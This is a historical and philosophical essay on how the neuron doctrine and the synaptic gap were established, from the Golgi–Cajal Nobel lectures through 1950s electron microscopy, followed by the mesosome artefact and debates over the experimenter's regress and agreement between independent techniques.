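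Held and Auerbach had drawn something real, but Held explained it with the wrong theory, so it was easy to make the mistake of rejecting the observation along with the theory.

### Stockholm, December 1906

Golgi and Cajal first met when they came to Stockholm for the Nobel Prize. Distillations quotes Gustaf Retzius, a Swedish anatomist on the Nobel committee, who said that Golgi had supplied the key to the nervous system but "only Ramón y Cajal taught us how to use it".

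Golgi spoke first, on 11 December, and went through the doctrine claim by claim. He concluded that none of the arguments for the nerve cell's independence "will stand examination". He disputed Cajal's account of the cerebellum in detail, and he described Cajal's results with the silver stain as the finest yet on the inside of the nerve cell. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* therefore unfairly states that he ignored Cajal's work.

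The lecture is known for its stubbornness, and Golgi conceded nothing in it, but he was also strict with evidence on his own side. Besides setting Apáthy's worms aside, he found the studies that derived a nerve cell from several embryonic cells "hardly conclusive", and he dismissed as speculation the German neurologist Franz Nissl's theory of a grey substance between the cells. One of his better points was an analogy with skin. Until recently, anatomists had thought that the cells in one of its layers were independent, but newer methods had shown bundles of fibrils passing between them. He saw no reason why the same could not happen with nerve cells.

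Cajal replied the next day with many examples of fibres ending on particular cells in the retina, cerebellum and spinal cord. He said he had worked for 25 years on nearly every part of the nervous system and had not found a single fact against this. If any fusions existed, he argued, they were accidents or deformities, and almost worthless compared with the nearly infinite number of free endings.

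Cajal relied most on the agreement between staining methods. Golgi's silver chromate, the dye methylene blue and the newer silver stains work by different chemistry, so they were unlikely to all produce the same false endings. This was a good answer to anyone who blamed the stain, but it did not address the limits of the light microscope, which he used with all three.

Cajal told the audience, "Our assertion can go no further than the revelations of contemporary methods." A future stain, he said, might reveal closer connections, perhaps a hidden system of threads that tied the nerve cells together as creepers tie the trees of a tropical forest. He admitted that the idea was attractive, because a single net would be much easier to analyse, but he didn't think nature was organised to make analysis easy.

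Many people still rejected the neuron doctrine after the lectures. In 1933, the year before he died, Cajal published *¿Neuronismo o Reticularismo?* ("Neuronism or Reticularism?"), which drew together his life's evidence for separate nerve cells. He was about eighty, and most of his field had agreed with him for decades, but he still thought the book was necessary, which suggests that the reticular theory had not gone away. The book's evidence still came from the light microscope.

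### Electrical or chemical transmission

Physiologists in these years were arguing about a different question, how a signal crosses the junction. In the nineteenth century, the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond had proposed that either the nerve ending releases a substance or its electrical current acts directly on the next cell. Both sides could accept that the cells were separate, so their dispute was largely within the neuron doctrine.

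The case for chemical transmission began with the nerves that control internal organs. In 1907 Walter Dixon stimulated the vagus nerve, which slows the heart, and found that an extract from that heart slowed a second one. Henry Dale suggested in 1914 that some of these nerves release acetylcholine. Otto Loewi usually gets the credit for proving chemical transmission, with a similar experiment on frog hearts in 1921. He later said that the idea came to him in a dream and that he had the answer by five in the morning. But according to Parker, the work took some weeks, and Loewi was lucky with the season. The frog's vagus nerve strongly slows the heart only in winter, and in a cold laboratory the acetylcholine broke down slowly enough for him to carry it from one heart to the other.

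These effects took several hundred milliseconds, which is fast enough for a heart but much too slow for a reflex. The Australian physiologist John Eccles therefore argued for years, often against Dale, that fast signals cross electrically. When evidence built up for acetylcholine at the junction between nerve and muscle, he proposed a compromise in which a slow chemical effect followed a fast electrical one.

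The argument changed when researchers began recording the voltage inside living cells, using a glass tube drawn out to a point fine enough to enter a cell. Paul Fatt and Bernard Katz used such electrodes on muscle in 1951. When they altered the muscle cell's own voltage, its response to the nerve changed as the chemical theory predicted and the electrical theory did not. Eccles partly conceded the point for muscle, but not for the brain and spinal cord.

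Fatt and Katz also found small electrical blips in resting frog muscle, when no signal was coming down the nerve. The blips came at random, and each was roughly a hundredth the size of a normal response. Curare, a poison that blocks acetylcholine's action on muscle, made them smaller. If each blip had come from a single molecule, curare should have made the blips rarer without changing their size. Katz and his colleagues concluded that the nerve ending releases acetylcholine in packets of many molecules, and that an impulse releases many packets at once.

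Inhibition in the spinal cord was the hardest case for an electrical theory to explain, because current spreading from an excited fibre should excite the next cell rather than inhibit it. Eccles proposed that the signal went through a small intermediate cell, which he called a Golgi cell, and predicted that the target would show a brief excitation followed by inhibition. His friend the philosopher Karl Popper had encouraged him to state the theory precisely enough for an experiment to refute it.

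In 1951 Eccles and his colleagues put electrodes with tips less than a micrometre wide into motor nerve cells in a cat's spinal cord. The inside of a resting nerve cell is electrically negative, and excitation makes it less so. When they stimulated the nerve from an opposing muscle, the motor cell became more negative without first being excited. They wrote in 1952 that this was the direct opposite of what the electrical theory predicted, and that the chemical theory was the only likely explanation left. Eccles reasoned that if inhibition was chemical, excitation probably was too. Dale compared Eccles's change of mind to Saul's on the road to Damascus.

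Parker gives Popper more credit than the electrodes, as part of a wider argument that tools have played only a minor role in neuroscience's revolutions. Eccles said something similar himself. But the two are hard to separate. Popper's advice gave Eccles a prediction that could fail, and it took an electrode inside the cell to make it fail. Without the prediction, he might have patched the theory again, as he had done for muscle. (The conclusion was also too general, since the same kind of electrode later revealed junctions where transmission is electrical.)

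Eccles's recordings also bore on the older question, though he hadn't made them for that purpose. A signal that arrived as excitation had inhibited the cell at the end of the path, which is hard to explain if the whole path is one continuous conductor.

### What was settled by 1953

Most anatomists and physiologists no longer doubted that vertebrate nerve cells are separate. Eccles and Dale had argued for years over what crosses the junction between cells, and both assumed that the junction existed. The belief that cells are separate rested on several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness. The stains might have missed the last stretch of a fibre, but that could not explain why degeneration after a cut stopped where it did. Degeneration was only indirect evidence of a boundary, but reflexes also pointed to one. A supporter of the nerve net could explain away any one of these results,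 but needed a different explanation for each.

This agreement did not cover the whole neuron doctrine. *Relating the neuron doctrine to the cell theory* (Guillery, 2007) argues that the doctrine claims more than that nervous tissue is made of cells like any other, and the additional claims were less secure. The American psychologist Karl Lashley cut out parts of rats' brains and tested the animals in mazes. Their memory loss depended on how much he had removed, and he concluded that the cortex stores memories across its whole extent. He opposed the idea that memory depends on changes at synapses. His view resembled Golgi's belief that nerve cells act in large groups, though it was not the reticular theory, and a boundary between cells could not refute it. Sherrington had also made an exception for invertebrates, so nerve cells might not be separate in every animal.

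No one could yet see the junction itself. Neither Cajal nor Sherrington had predicted a clear space of a particular width, and no one could say whether each cell kept a complete membrane there. The silver stains that showed bulbs in the spinal cord showed almost no endings in the cerebral cortex. Cajal had proposed in 1892 that fibres there contact the small spines on the dendrites. Sixty years later anatomists still disagreed about whether he was right, and some thought the spines were artefacts.

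## 1953 to 1959: what the electron microscope showed

The electron microscope was more than twenty years old before anyone used it to look at a synapse. Ernst Ruska, Max Knoll and Bodo von Borries built the first two-stage instrument in 1931, with a magnetic lens that magnified 13 times. Ruska's later version magnified 12,000 times, according to *From EM to AI*, a 2026 review of cell imaging. By then the main obstacle was that nobody could slice tissue thinly enough.

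### How electrons form an image

A beam of electrons behaves as a wave, and its wavelength gets shorter as the electrons go faster. At 50,000 volts, a common setting at the time, the wavelength is about 0.005 nanometres, roughly a hundred thousand times shorter than that of green light. The resolution doesn't improve by the same factor, because magnetic lenses focus badly unless the electrons form a very narrow cone. This limits the numerical aperture to perhaps 0.005, compared with 1.4 for a good glass lens. The formula for the light microscope then gives a resolution of 0.005 / (2 × 0.005), or about half a nanometre. In practice, tissue sections showed less detail than that, but a gap of 20 nanometres was easily large enough to see.

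Inside the microscope, a hot wire at one end of a column gives off electrons, and a high voltage speeds them towards the other end. Pumps remove the air, which would scatter the beam. One magnetic lens, the condenser, concentrates the beam on the specimen. The objective lens forms an enlarged image from the electrons that pass through it, and the projection lens enlarges that image again and casts it onto a glowing screen or a photographic plate.

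The contrast in the picture comes from atoms in the specimen scattering electrons. Heavy atoms scatter them much more than light ones do. A small aperture below the specimen blocks the scattered electrons, so a spot with many heavy atoms sends few electrons to the plate and looks dark on the print.

Brain tissue is hard to image with an electron microscope. Its water would boil away in the vacuum. It consists mostly of light elements such as carbon and oxygen, so a membrane scatters electrons only slightly more than the fluid beside it. Ordinary slices are also far too thick. A section must be thinner than about 100 nanometres, and the surviving Golgi sections that Bentivoglio and colleagues measured are at least 1,500 times thicker.

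### Osmium, plastic and broken glass

Before cutting tissue, a microscopist has to fix it with a chemical that holds its structures in place. Osmium tetroxide does this well. Max Schultze used it on a marine protozoan in 1865, and Porter and Kallman (1953), in *The Properties and Effects of Osmium Tetroxide as a Tissue Fixative*, thought it remarkable that anyone had tried so obscure a compound that early. It reacts with the fatty molecules in membranes and leaves osmium there, and because osmium is one of the heaviest elements, the membranes show up as dark lines in an electron microscope.

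But the usual osmium solutions distorted cells in ways that mattered at this scale. In *A study of fixation for electron microscopy* (1952), George Palade, a Romanian cell biologist at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, reported that tissue turns acid before the osmium has fixed it, and that this probably causes the distortion. Grinding the tissue up directly in the osmium solution did not prevent it, and neither did chemicals that block the tissue's enzymes. Adding a buffer, which keeps acidity steady, helped. Palade recommended 1 per cent osmium tetroxide at pH 7.3 to 7.5, about the same as blood.

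Fixed tissue is still too soft to cut thinly, so microscopists replaced its water with alcohol, soaked it in liquid butyl methacrylate, and let the liquid harden into a clear plastic.

Earlier ways of cutting tissue were elaborate. Some people sliced it into wedges and looked only at the thin edge, while others built machines that drove a blade at very high speed. Latta and Hartmann (1950) cut their sections with the edge of a piece of broken plate glass, a much cheaper method that lasted (*Use of a Glass Edge in Thin Sectioning for Electron Microscopy*). *Improved Knife-Holders for Thin-sectioning with Rotary Microtomes*, by Dempsey and Lansing, soon described better ways of mounting knives on an ordinary slicing machine. By then, butyl methacrylate was the preferred plastic.

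These methods made a great difference to Sanford Palay, an American anatomist. In 1948 he joined the Rockefeller Institute for a year to study chromosomes with an electron microscope. Nobody could cut suitable sections, so he made thin plastic replicas and examined those instead. Palade later invited him back for six months to learn the new techniques, according to the memoir *Sanford Louis Palay* (Peters, Rosenbluth and colleagues, 2004). By 1952 Palay had a good fixative, a good plastic and a good knife, none of which had been available in 1948.

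### Squid, crayfish and guinea pig

Robertson (1953), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published one of the first electron microscope accounts of a synapse. *Ultrastructure of Two Invertebrate Synapses* described junctions between giant nerve fibres in the squid and the crayfish. Robertson wanted to combine the microscope's images with physiological experiments, which are easier on such fibres than on the small, crowded cells of a mammal's brain.

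To find the synapse, Robertson cut slices 10 to 20 micrometres thick and searched them with a light microscope. He then trimmed the block to about one square millimetre around the synapse and cut slices about 0.1 micrometre thick with a glass knife. He dissolved the plastic out of these slices and coated them lightly with chromium to bring out the relief.

The receiving fibre turned out to send many small outgrowths through the sheaths around the two fibres, and these lay closely against the sending fibre. A membrane seemed to wrap each outgrowth completely, and the sending fibre had a membrane of its own. But in many places the two membranes appeared to fuse into one of double thickness. In others a space of up to several hundred ångströms lay between them. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre.)

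Robertson thought the preparation had probably produced the space. He wrote that it was impossible to say "with any degree of certainty" whether the living synapse had such a space. He was more confident about the distance from the inside of one fibre to the inside of the other, which he put at about 60 nanometres, the thickness of the two membranes together.

This was already good evidence against the reticular theory, at least for these animals, because a double barrier separated the contents of the two fibres even where the membranes seemed to fuse. Later accounts treat the gap as the great discovery of the electron microscope, but one of the first people to see it suspected it was damage.

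The angle of the cut may explain some of the apparent fusion. In a section 100 nanometres thick, the shadow of one membrane hides a 20-nanometre gap if the membranes tilt more than about 11 degrees from the direction of the beam. In a section half as thick, the gap stays visible up to a tilt of about 23 degrees. Thinner sections therefore made the gap easier to find, even without a better microscope.

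Also in 1953, the Swedish anatomist Fritiof Sjöstrand published a brief account of the synapses of rods, the cells that respond to dim light, in the guinea pig's retina. Branches of the next cells in the pathway push into the base of each rod, so a single slice shows several small outlines inside a larger one, but not which cells the small outlines belong to. Sjöstrand worked out the arrangement in 1958 by reconstructing the junction in three dimensions from a long series of slices.

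### Vesicles beside the membrane

The fixative osmium tetroxide soaks into tissue slowly, and cells deep in a block can deteriorate before it reaches them. Palay avoided this in rats by injecting the fixative into the fourth ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brainstem. The abducens nucleus, a group of motor cells that control an eye muscle, lies close to the surface there, so the fixative reached it quickly.

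One Saturday in August 1953, Palay was alone in the laboratory, examining sections of this nucleus. He found club-shaped outlines pressed against the cell bodies and dendrites. They were full of mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, and also contained many tiny round sacs, called vesicles, crowded against the membrane facing the other cell. The two cells' membranes looked thick and dark there, and a thin space separated them. Earlier that summer another microscopist, George Pappas, had shown Palay a cluster of similar vesicles in an amoeba. Palay telephoned him at home with the news.

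Peters and colleagues quote Palay's later recollection that he was "the first one to see the synaptic junction". This could be true only for mammals, because Robertson had submitted his paper on the squid and crayfish in January. But Palay's material showed much more. In 1954 he and Palade reported the vesicles at a meeting of American anatomists. At another meeting the same year, Eduardo De Robertis and Stanley Bennett of the University of Washington reported vesicles in nerve endings of the frog and the earthworm.

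De Robertis and Bennett published the full paper on those animals, *Some Features of the Submicroscopic Morphology of Synapses in Frog and Earthworm*, in January 1955. They measured each membrane at 7 to 10 nanometres and the space between them at 10 to 15. The whole junction was 24 to 35 nanometres across, about half of Robertson's figure. The membranes were far thinner than the 30 nanometres he had given for each, but the two results do not strictly conflict, because the animals and the preparation both differed.

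They called the sacs synaptic vesicles and measured them at 20 to 50 nanometres. In the earthworm, some long vesicles seemed to extend through holes in the sending cell's membrane into the gap. In the frog, they saw fine filaments inside the sending fibre that ran up to the vesicles and ended short of the synapse. At this synapse, at least, Cajal had been right to argue that neurofibrils do not cross from one cell into the next.

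Palay and Palade published *The fine structure of neurons* (1955) in the same journal issue. The paper is mainly about the inside of the nerve cell, and most of its findings concern the Nissl substance, clumps that anatomists had long seen in stained cell bodies. The micrographs showed that these clumps were stacks of membrane with clusters of tiny granules. The paper also contains a very clear picture of a single synapse in the abducens nucleus. It shows an axon's ending, with its mitochondria and vesicles, and a gap of about 20 nanometres between the ending and the cell it contacts.

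### Palay's paper of 1956

A year later Palay published a paper devoted to synapses, *Synapses in the central nervous system*. Peters and colleagues call it the first description of the fine structure of synapses in the mammalian nervous system and say it was the work he was most proud of. He had now examined rat tissue from the medulla (the lowest part of the brainstem), the cerebellum and the cerebral cortex. These regions differ greatly in what they do and in how their cells look, so a structure found in all three was unlikely to be limited to particular parts of the brain.

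Palay found the same basic arrangement in each. The two cells' membranes faced each other about 200 ångströms (20 nanometres) apart and did not fuse at any point. The vesicles lay on the sending side and were between about 200 and 650 ångströms across.

Cajal had also reported finding no fusion, but Palay's microscope could show joins too small for Cajal's. If the cells had been continuous, Palay should have found places where the membranes stopped and the contents of one cell ran into the other.

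The result still depended on small samples. A contact one micrometre across would take about twenty slices to cover at 50 nanometres each, and most micrographs show only one slice. A narrow bridge between the cells could lie in a slice that nobody photographed. As more pictures showed two whole membranes, it became hard to believe that bridges were common enough to form a general net, but no number of pictures could rule out an occasional one. Palay limited how far he would generalise from what he had seen.

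The vesicles also fitted Sherrington's inference that signals cross the junction in only one direction. Palay's synapses had vesicles on one side and no matching ones on the other. Robertson had noticed a different asymmetry in the squid and crayfish, where filaments were packed much more tightly in the receiving fibre than in the sending one. He suggested only that this might be related to one-way conduction.

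### Recognising a nerve ending in a thin slice

Electron micrographs were hard to interpret. Unlike Golgi's stain, an electron micrograph shows every cell in the field, including the supporting cells, but only the parts that lie within an extremely thin slice. A winding axon appears as a small oval in one section and may be absent from the next.

Palay could therefore rarely follow a fibre from its cell body to its end. He usually identified an outline as an axon's ending by its shape, contents and position against another cell. Cajal, Held and other light microscopists had already drawn swollen endings on motor cells, and some had seen mitochondria in them. A club-shaped outline full of mitochondria on the surface of a motor cell matched those descriptions, so Palay had good reason to identify it as one of these endings.

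Robertson used similar clues. He located the synapse with a light microscope before examining any of it with the electron microscope, and he knew the general layout in the squid from an earlier light-microscope study by the English zoologist John Z. Young. Within the junction, he used the dense filaments to tell which outlines belonged to the receiving fibre, a method he called "fairly reliable".

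If a microscopist recognises endings by their vesicles, he cannot use the same pictures as independent evidence that all endings contain vesicles. He needs another way to identify some of the endings, and the old method of cutting nerves provides one. De Robertis used it in 1956 to study synapses in the guinea pig's acoustic ganglion. If an outline changes after the nerve is cut, it probably belonged to a fibre from that nerve, whatever it contained to begin with.

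The first stretch of the axon, where it leaves the cell body, took much longer to identify in electron micrographs. It was the most likely place for a nerve impulse to start, and anatomists had known where to find it since Deiters's time. But according to Peters and colleagues, they still could not recognise it in micrographs in 1964. Palay and others described its distinguishing features in 1968. During this later work, Palay became very fond of Golgi's black reaction because images of whole stained cells helped him interpret the fragments in his micrographs.

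Microscopists also relied on physiology to say what the vesicles did. Katz and his colleagues had already concluded that nerve endings release acetylcholine in packets. The vesicles seemed suitable containers and were crowded against the membrane where release would occur, so it was natural to think that each held one packet. In the earthworm, De Robertis and Bennett saw vesicles poking through the membrane, which looked like release in progress.

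The match was persuasive, but the pictures did not establish it. A micrograph shows where dense material lies in dead tissue, but not which molecules a vesicle contains or whether it is moving towards the membrane or away from it. Pappas's amoeba had clusters of similar vesicles round a contractile vacuole, which pumps out water. Without the electrical recordings from frog muscle, someone could reasonably have guessed that the vesicles in nerve endings helped remove water too.

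This was still a useful way to work. The electrical recordings came from living, unstained muscle and the micrographs from fixed tissue, so it would have been a considerable coincidence for both to suggest small, separate packages at the same place. But the electron microscope supplied only one of these two kinds of evidence.

### What the micrographs settled

Palay regarded his findings as confirmation of the neuron doctrine. This is fair for the doctrine's anatomical claim, because he had shown two complete membranes at junctions in three parts of the brain.

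It is less fair as a verdict on the whole doctrine, whose wider claims Guillery stresses. The micrographs settled whether neurons are discontinuous, but they provided no evidence on the doctrine's developmental and functional claims and did not address Golgi's argument from the dentate gyrus.

Few people still needed persuading of Cajal's theory by the time the electron microscope pictures appeared. The pictures removed a remaining doubt about the junction between neurons rather than deciding between two evenly matched theories.

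The electron micrographs also showed that Golgi's side deserved more credit for its observations. Someone who reported that one fibre ran into the next without a visible break could have been accurately describing the image in a light microscope, but was wrong to assume that there was no break too small to see.

The clearest example is the covering of motor cells in the spinal cord. In 1956 Young and the American microscopist Ralph Wyckoff published electron micrographs of these cells. The pictures were poor by the standard Palay and Palade had set, but they showed that endings covered the cells densely. Held and Auerbach had drawn this dense covering, and supporters of the neuron doctrine, including Young, had dismissed it as an artefact.

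Keith Richardson, who prepared tissue for microscopy in Young's department at University College London, then went back to the light microscope. He developed a preparation similar to Auerbach's, and it showed the same dense covering of endings as the electron micrographs. The electron microscope had shown that the winning side was wrong on this point, but a light microscope could have settled it earlier for anyone who used a suitable stain and was willing to believe the result.

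The two unbroken membranes Palay saw were evidence against the threads that Held had reported running from the endings into the cell below. But few people paid attention to the confirmation of Held's dense covering, probably because the neuron doctrine had already won and few of its supporters had a reason to ask which of their opponents' drawings had been accurate.

### Gray's two types

Anatomists still did not know where the synapses in the cerebral cortex were. Donald Sholl, a statistician who had turned to anatomy in Young's department, worked on the question for a long time. He suspected, as Cajal had, that they were on the small spines of the dendrites, but the light microscope could not resolve the contacts.

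Gray, a colleague who had been struggling to fix the ear of a locust, took up the problem after hearing Sholl and Richardson discuss it over lunch. He answered it in *Axo-somatic and axo-dendritic synapses of the cerebral cortex* (Gray, 1959). The cortex suited the methods of the time because it lies at the surface of the brain, where even a fixative that spreads slowly can reach it quickly. After the osmium, he treated the tissue with phosphotungstic acid, which contains another heavy metal and showed the dense material around the junctions especially clearly.

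Gray showed that axons form synapses on the spines, which ruled out both the idea that spines were artefacts and some anatomists' view that they were axon endings stuck to the dendrite. Inside many spines he also found a stack of flattened sacs and dark plates, which he called the spine apparatus. Its function was still unclear forty years later.

He then divided the synapses into two types. Type 1 synapses, which he found on the spines, have a much thicker dark layer under the receiving membrane than on the sending side. The gap is wider and contains dense material, and the specialised zone takes up most of the area where the cells touch. Type 2 synapses, which he found on cell bodies and the main stems of dendrites, are nearly symmetrical, and their specialised zone takes up only a small part of the contact. Because several differences occurred together, he could classify the synapses without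 judging any one difference exactly.

The dense material in the gap may also help hold the cells together. Gray noticed that at the damaged edges of his blocks, where cells had burst, the thick layer from the receiving cell often stayed attached to the sending cell. Cajal was therefore close to right when he imagined a granular cement in 1906.

Gray later found out why the silver stains had shown so few endings. The stains colour rings of fine filaments, which only some endings in the spinal cord contain and endings in the cortex lack. Cajal's stain had therefore missed many of the endings that Held drew, and practically all of those in the cortex.

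The two types looked as though they had different functions, but the pictures alone could not show what those functions were. Other researchers later linked vesicle shape to function in the cerebellum, where physiologists already knew which endings excite a cell and which inhibit it. Marc Colonnier, working with Gray, then found that the vesicle shapes in the cortex generally matched the two types. Anatomists now commonly treat type 1 synapses as excitatory and type 2 as inhibitory, though there are exceptions.

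## From the 1950s on: telling real structures from artefacts

The microscopists who photographed synapses in the 1950s used dead tissue that they had soaked in osmium, dried and set in plastic. Robertson reasonably suspected that this treatment had opened the gap he saw in the squid and the crayfish. In the same years, other microscopists applied similar methods to bacteria and found a structure that most biologists accepted as real for about twenty years and then rejected.

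### The mesosome

In 1953 Chapman and Hillier cut thin sections of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* and saw dense bodies near the new wall growing across a dividing cell. They guessed that the bodies helped build the wall. Five years later Antoinette Ryter and her colleagues published a more reliable way of fixing bacteria with osmium tetroxide, and better sections showed that such bodies were made of folded membrane. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James named them mesosomes.

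By 1974 biologists had credited mesosomes with energy production, secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation, spore formation and DNA replication, according to Higgins and Daneo-Moore in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells*. Biologists had based most of these proposals on where the mesosomes lay and how many there were in cells doing a particular job. Nobody had properly purified mesosomes or found an enzyme that clearly occurred only in them.

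The proposal about DNA was the most attractive. A bacterium has to move two copies of its DNA apart before it divides, and in 1963 François Jacob and two colleagues suggested that the copies are attached to the cell membrane, which separates them by growing between them. Ryter's sections of *Bacillus subtilis* seemed to show the attachment, because mesosomes touched both the DNA and the cell membrane. In Ryter's model, the mesosome split in two and each half took one copy of the DNA.

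### Freezing instead of fixing

Nanne Nanninga began to doubt the mesosome in the late 1960s, while working in Woutera van Iterson's laboratory in Amsterdam. Van Iterson had written a classic study of mesosomes and thought they might be the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria. According to *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a colleague's memoir, van Iterson also took their contact with DNA as support for Jacob's theory.

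Nanninga was using freeze-fracture, which Hans Moor and his colleagues in Zurich had introduced in 1961. The microscopist freezes living cells, breaks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with metal and examines the replica. The method needs no fixative. Nanninga found hardly any mesosomes in unfixed *Bacillus subtilis*, but they appeared when he treated the bacteria with osmium tetroxide before freezing them. The species, the freezing and the microscope were the same in both cases, so the fixative had to be responsible for the difference. Either it preserved a fragile structure that freezing alone did not, or it caused the structure to form.

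In his memoir *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023), Nanninga remembers disbelief and "sometimes outspoken hostility" when he presented this at conferences. He softened the last sentence of his 1971 paper to a warning that "some care is needed" with fixed material.

His critics had some reason for doubt, because freeze-fracture was new and its inventors had misread their pictures. The inventors thought the break ran along the outer faces of a membrane, but in 1966 Daniel Branton argued that it splits the membrane down the middle. Nanninga helped to confirm this by making replicas of both halves of the same broken bacterium. To find the first matching pair, he laid out prints of the two replicas on the library floor, about 10 square metres for each, and walked over them with a pointing stick.

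Higgins and Daneo-Moore repeated the comparison on another bacterium, *Streptococcus faecalis*. They counted how many freeze-fractured cells showed a mesosome after different treatments.

| Treatment before freezing | Cells showing a mesosome (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None, frozen directly | 2 |
| Chilled over ice | 6 |
| Chilled over ice, glycerol added | 50 |
| Fixed in osmium tetroxide (best fractures) | 65 |
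| Fixed in glutaraldehyde | 72 |

Mesosomes appeared on average about 92 per cent less often in unfixed cells than in fixed ones, but Higgins and Daneo-Moore still thought they were real. They first checked whether a fixative might stop some of the cell's chemistry before the rest and so set off a burst of membrane growth, but it stopped DNA, RNA and protein synthesis alike. They then proposed that a mesosome in an unfixed cell usually breaks straight across, which makes it hard to recognise, while fixatives and glycerol make it break along its surface.

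They also had earlier evidence that mesosomes responded to the living cell's activity. When they blocked DNA synthesis, mesosomes seemed to shrink, and when they blocked protein synthesis with the antibiotic chloramphenicol, the average area nearly doubled. These responses do not prove that mesosomes were real, because the drugs may have altered the membranes before the fixative acted on them. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* (2022) describes many mesosome-like structures in *Bacillus subtilis* after treatment with a toxin, and notes that other antibacterial drugs often have the same effect.

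The argument about awkward fractures no longer held once microscopists could slice frozen cells instead of breaking them. For *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), Jacques Dubochet and his colleagues froze bacteria without letting ice crystals form, cut sections, and examined the sections while still frozen, with no fixative, stain or drying. A mesosome should have been visible in a slice even if it tended to break the wrong way. Microbiologists had been giving up the belief that mesosomes were real since the late 1970s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* dates the end of that belief to about 1983.

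Some bacteria do have folded inner membranes. In *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans*, Afonso, Botting and colleagues (2026) froze cells rapidly in liquid ethane, without fixative, and found folds resembling mesosomes in about 35 per cent of them. They argue that the folds are real partly because they recurred across separate cultures of two strains. That is weak evidence, since the mesosomes of the 1960s also recurred reliably. The team also moved all the cells from agar into a salt solution before freezing them, and reported no comparison without that step. Other groups have seen similar folds in frozen cells of other species, which is stronger evidence.

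### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described the general problem while studying the search for gravitational waves. He began fieldwork in 1972, when physicists were arguing about whether Joseph Weber had detected any. In his first paper on the subject, in 1975, he argued that repeating an experiment cannot by itself show whether a phenomenon is real, because nobody can tell whether the repeat was good enough (Collins, 2016, *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*). A good detector should find strong gravitational waves only if they are reaching the Earth, so physicists cannot tell which detectors are good without already knowing whether the waves are there, which is what they need a good detector to find out. In 1985 Collins named this the experimenter's regress.

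Higgins and Daneo-Moore judged the quality of a picture partly by whether it contained what they were looking for. They analysed only fractures in which the inside of the cell looked finely granular, because "mesosomes were rarely observed" where it looked smeared. Most of their osmium-fixed cells looked smeared, and in most of those experiments only 8 to 14 per cent showed a mesosome. The 65 per cent in the table comes from the best fractures. Even so, smearing may well be a sign of a bad fracture.

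Scientists can sometimes escape the regress by finding a fault they can assess without knowing the disputed answer. Weber's critics complained that signals he had matched between two detectors came from data taken four hours apart. They also doubted that his apparatus could produce the narrow coincidences he claimed. Anyone could assess those complaints without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. An article in Nautilus calls the critics' results "far more credible" than Weber's and dates the physicists' consensus against him to 1975.

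There was similar evidence in favour of freezing. In 1963 Moor and Mühlethaler reported that frozen yeast cells could go on growing after they thawed, which no cell does after treatment with osmium tetroxide. This does not prove that freezing spares every small structure, but it was a reason to trust freezing more than chemical fixing, whatever one thought about mesosomes.

### Hacking's platelets and Culp's independent techniques

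The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that working microscopists had a practical way of recognising artefacts. His main example, in *Microscopes* (1983), is dense bodies, small dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. Hacking's teacher, Richard Skaer, expected to prove they were artefacts. He put slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, photographed them with the electron microscope, and then looked at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light given off by a dye. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes Skaer knew he had been wrong.

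Electron beams and glowing dyes have almost nothing in common physically, so Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern. This argument works well against an artefact of the microscope, but less well against an artefact of the preparation, because both microscopes imaged the same slices. Nobody could run even this check on the mesosome, because a light microscope cannot show anything so small inside a bacterium.

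The grid supplied another argument. A manufacturer draws it large, in pen and ink, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal on the result. Anyone who then sees the right letters through a microscope has good reason to trust the microscope at that scale. (Researchers later tested tools for artificial networks from the other direction, by running them on networks with random weights.)

Hacking also gave great weight to intervention. We believe in a part of a cell more firmly after we have pushed a fine glass needle into it and watched the fluid go in. The mesosome shows that intervention can mislead too, because Higgins and Daneo-Moore intervened with drugs and got a regular response. But someone injecting a cell watches the needle as it moves, whereas Higgins and Daneo-Moore could see the result only after fixing the cells.

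Sylvia Culp, another philosopher, used the argument from agreement to reply to Collins. She argued in 1995 that when two independent techniques give the same result, their agreement supports both the result and the techniques. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "independent". Techniques can rely on different physical processes, or researchers can use different theoretical assumptions to interpret the results. Culp's example was DNA sequencing, where methods that differ in both ways often agree. The best-known case comes from physics, where Jean Perrin counted thirteen independent ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance.

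Jacob Stegenga objected in 2009 that different techniques often disagree, and that when they agree it is hard to tell whether they are really independent. The mesosome is a good example of the second problem. Higgins and Daneo-Moore found mesosomes in 78 per cent of thin sections and 72 per cent of freeze fractures, and noted how well the two techniques agreed, but both sets of cells had been fixed in glutaraldehyde. The number of techniques matters less than whether they share the step that could have produced the structure.

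### What persuaded the microbiologists

Philosophers have argued for decades about how microbiologists came to reject the mesosome. Nicolas Rasmussen, a historian of science, began the argument in 1993, when he used the case to attack the idea of testing results by agreement between methods. According to *Defending Robustness* (Culp 1994), he pointed out that microscopists had spent fifteen years preparing bacteria in various ways and taking the results as evidence for mesosomes before they decided that the preparations had created them. He thought that agreement had not helped them choose between conflicting observations, and that Collins's regress was obvious throughout.

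Culp replied that microbiologists had used agreement between independent techniques to show that the mesosome was an artefact, or at least could have. In *Mesosomes*, Hudson (1999) rejected this as well. He argued that microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", in which they asked which process was reliable and then believed what it showed, rather than counting the techniques that agreed.

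Hudson's account seems to fit Nanninga's experiment best, since the experiment compared two treatments and depended on a reason for preferring one of them. It also explains why a few pictures of frozen cells could outweigh many pictures of fixed ones. But a process must be shown to be reliable, and the kind of agreement Culp describes is one way to do that. Rasmussen's point still applies to anyone who counts preparations without asking what they have in common.

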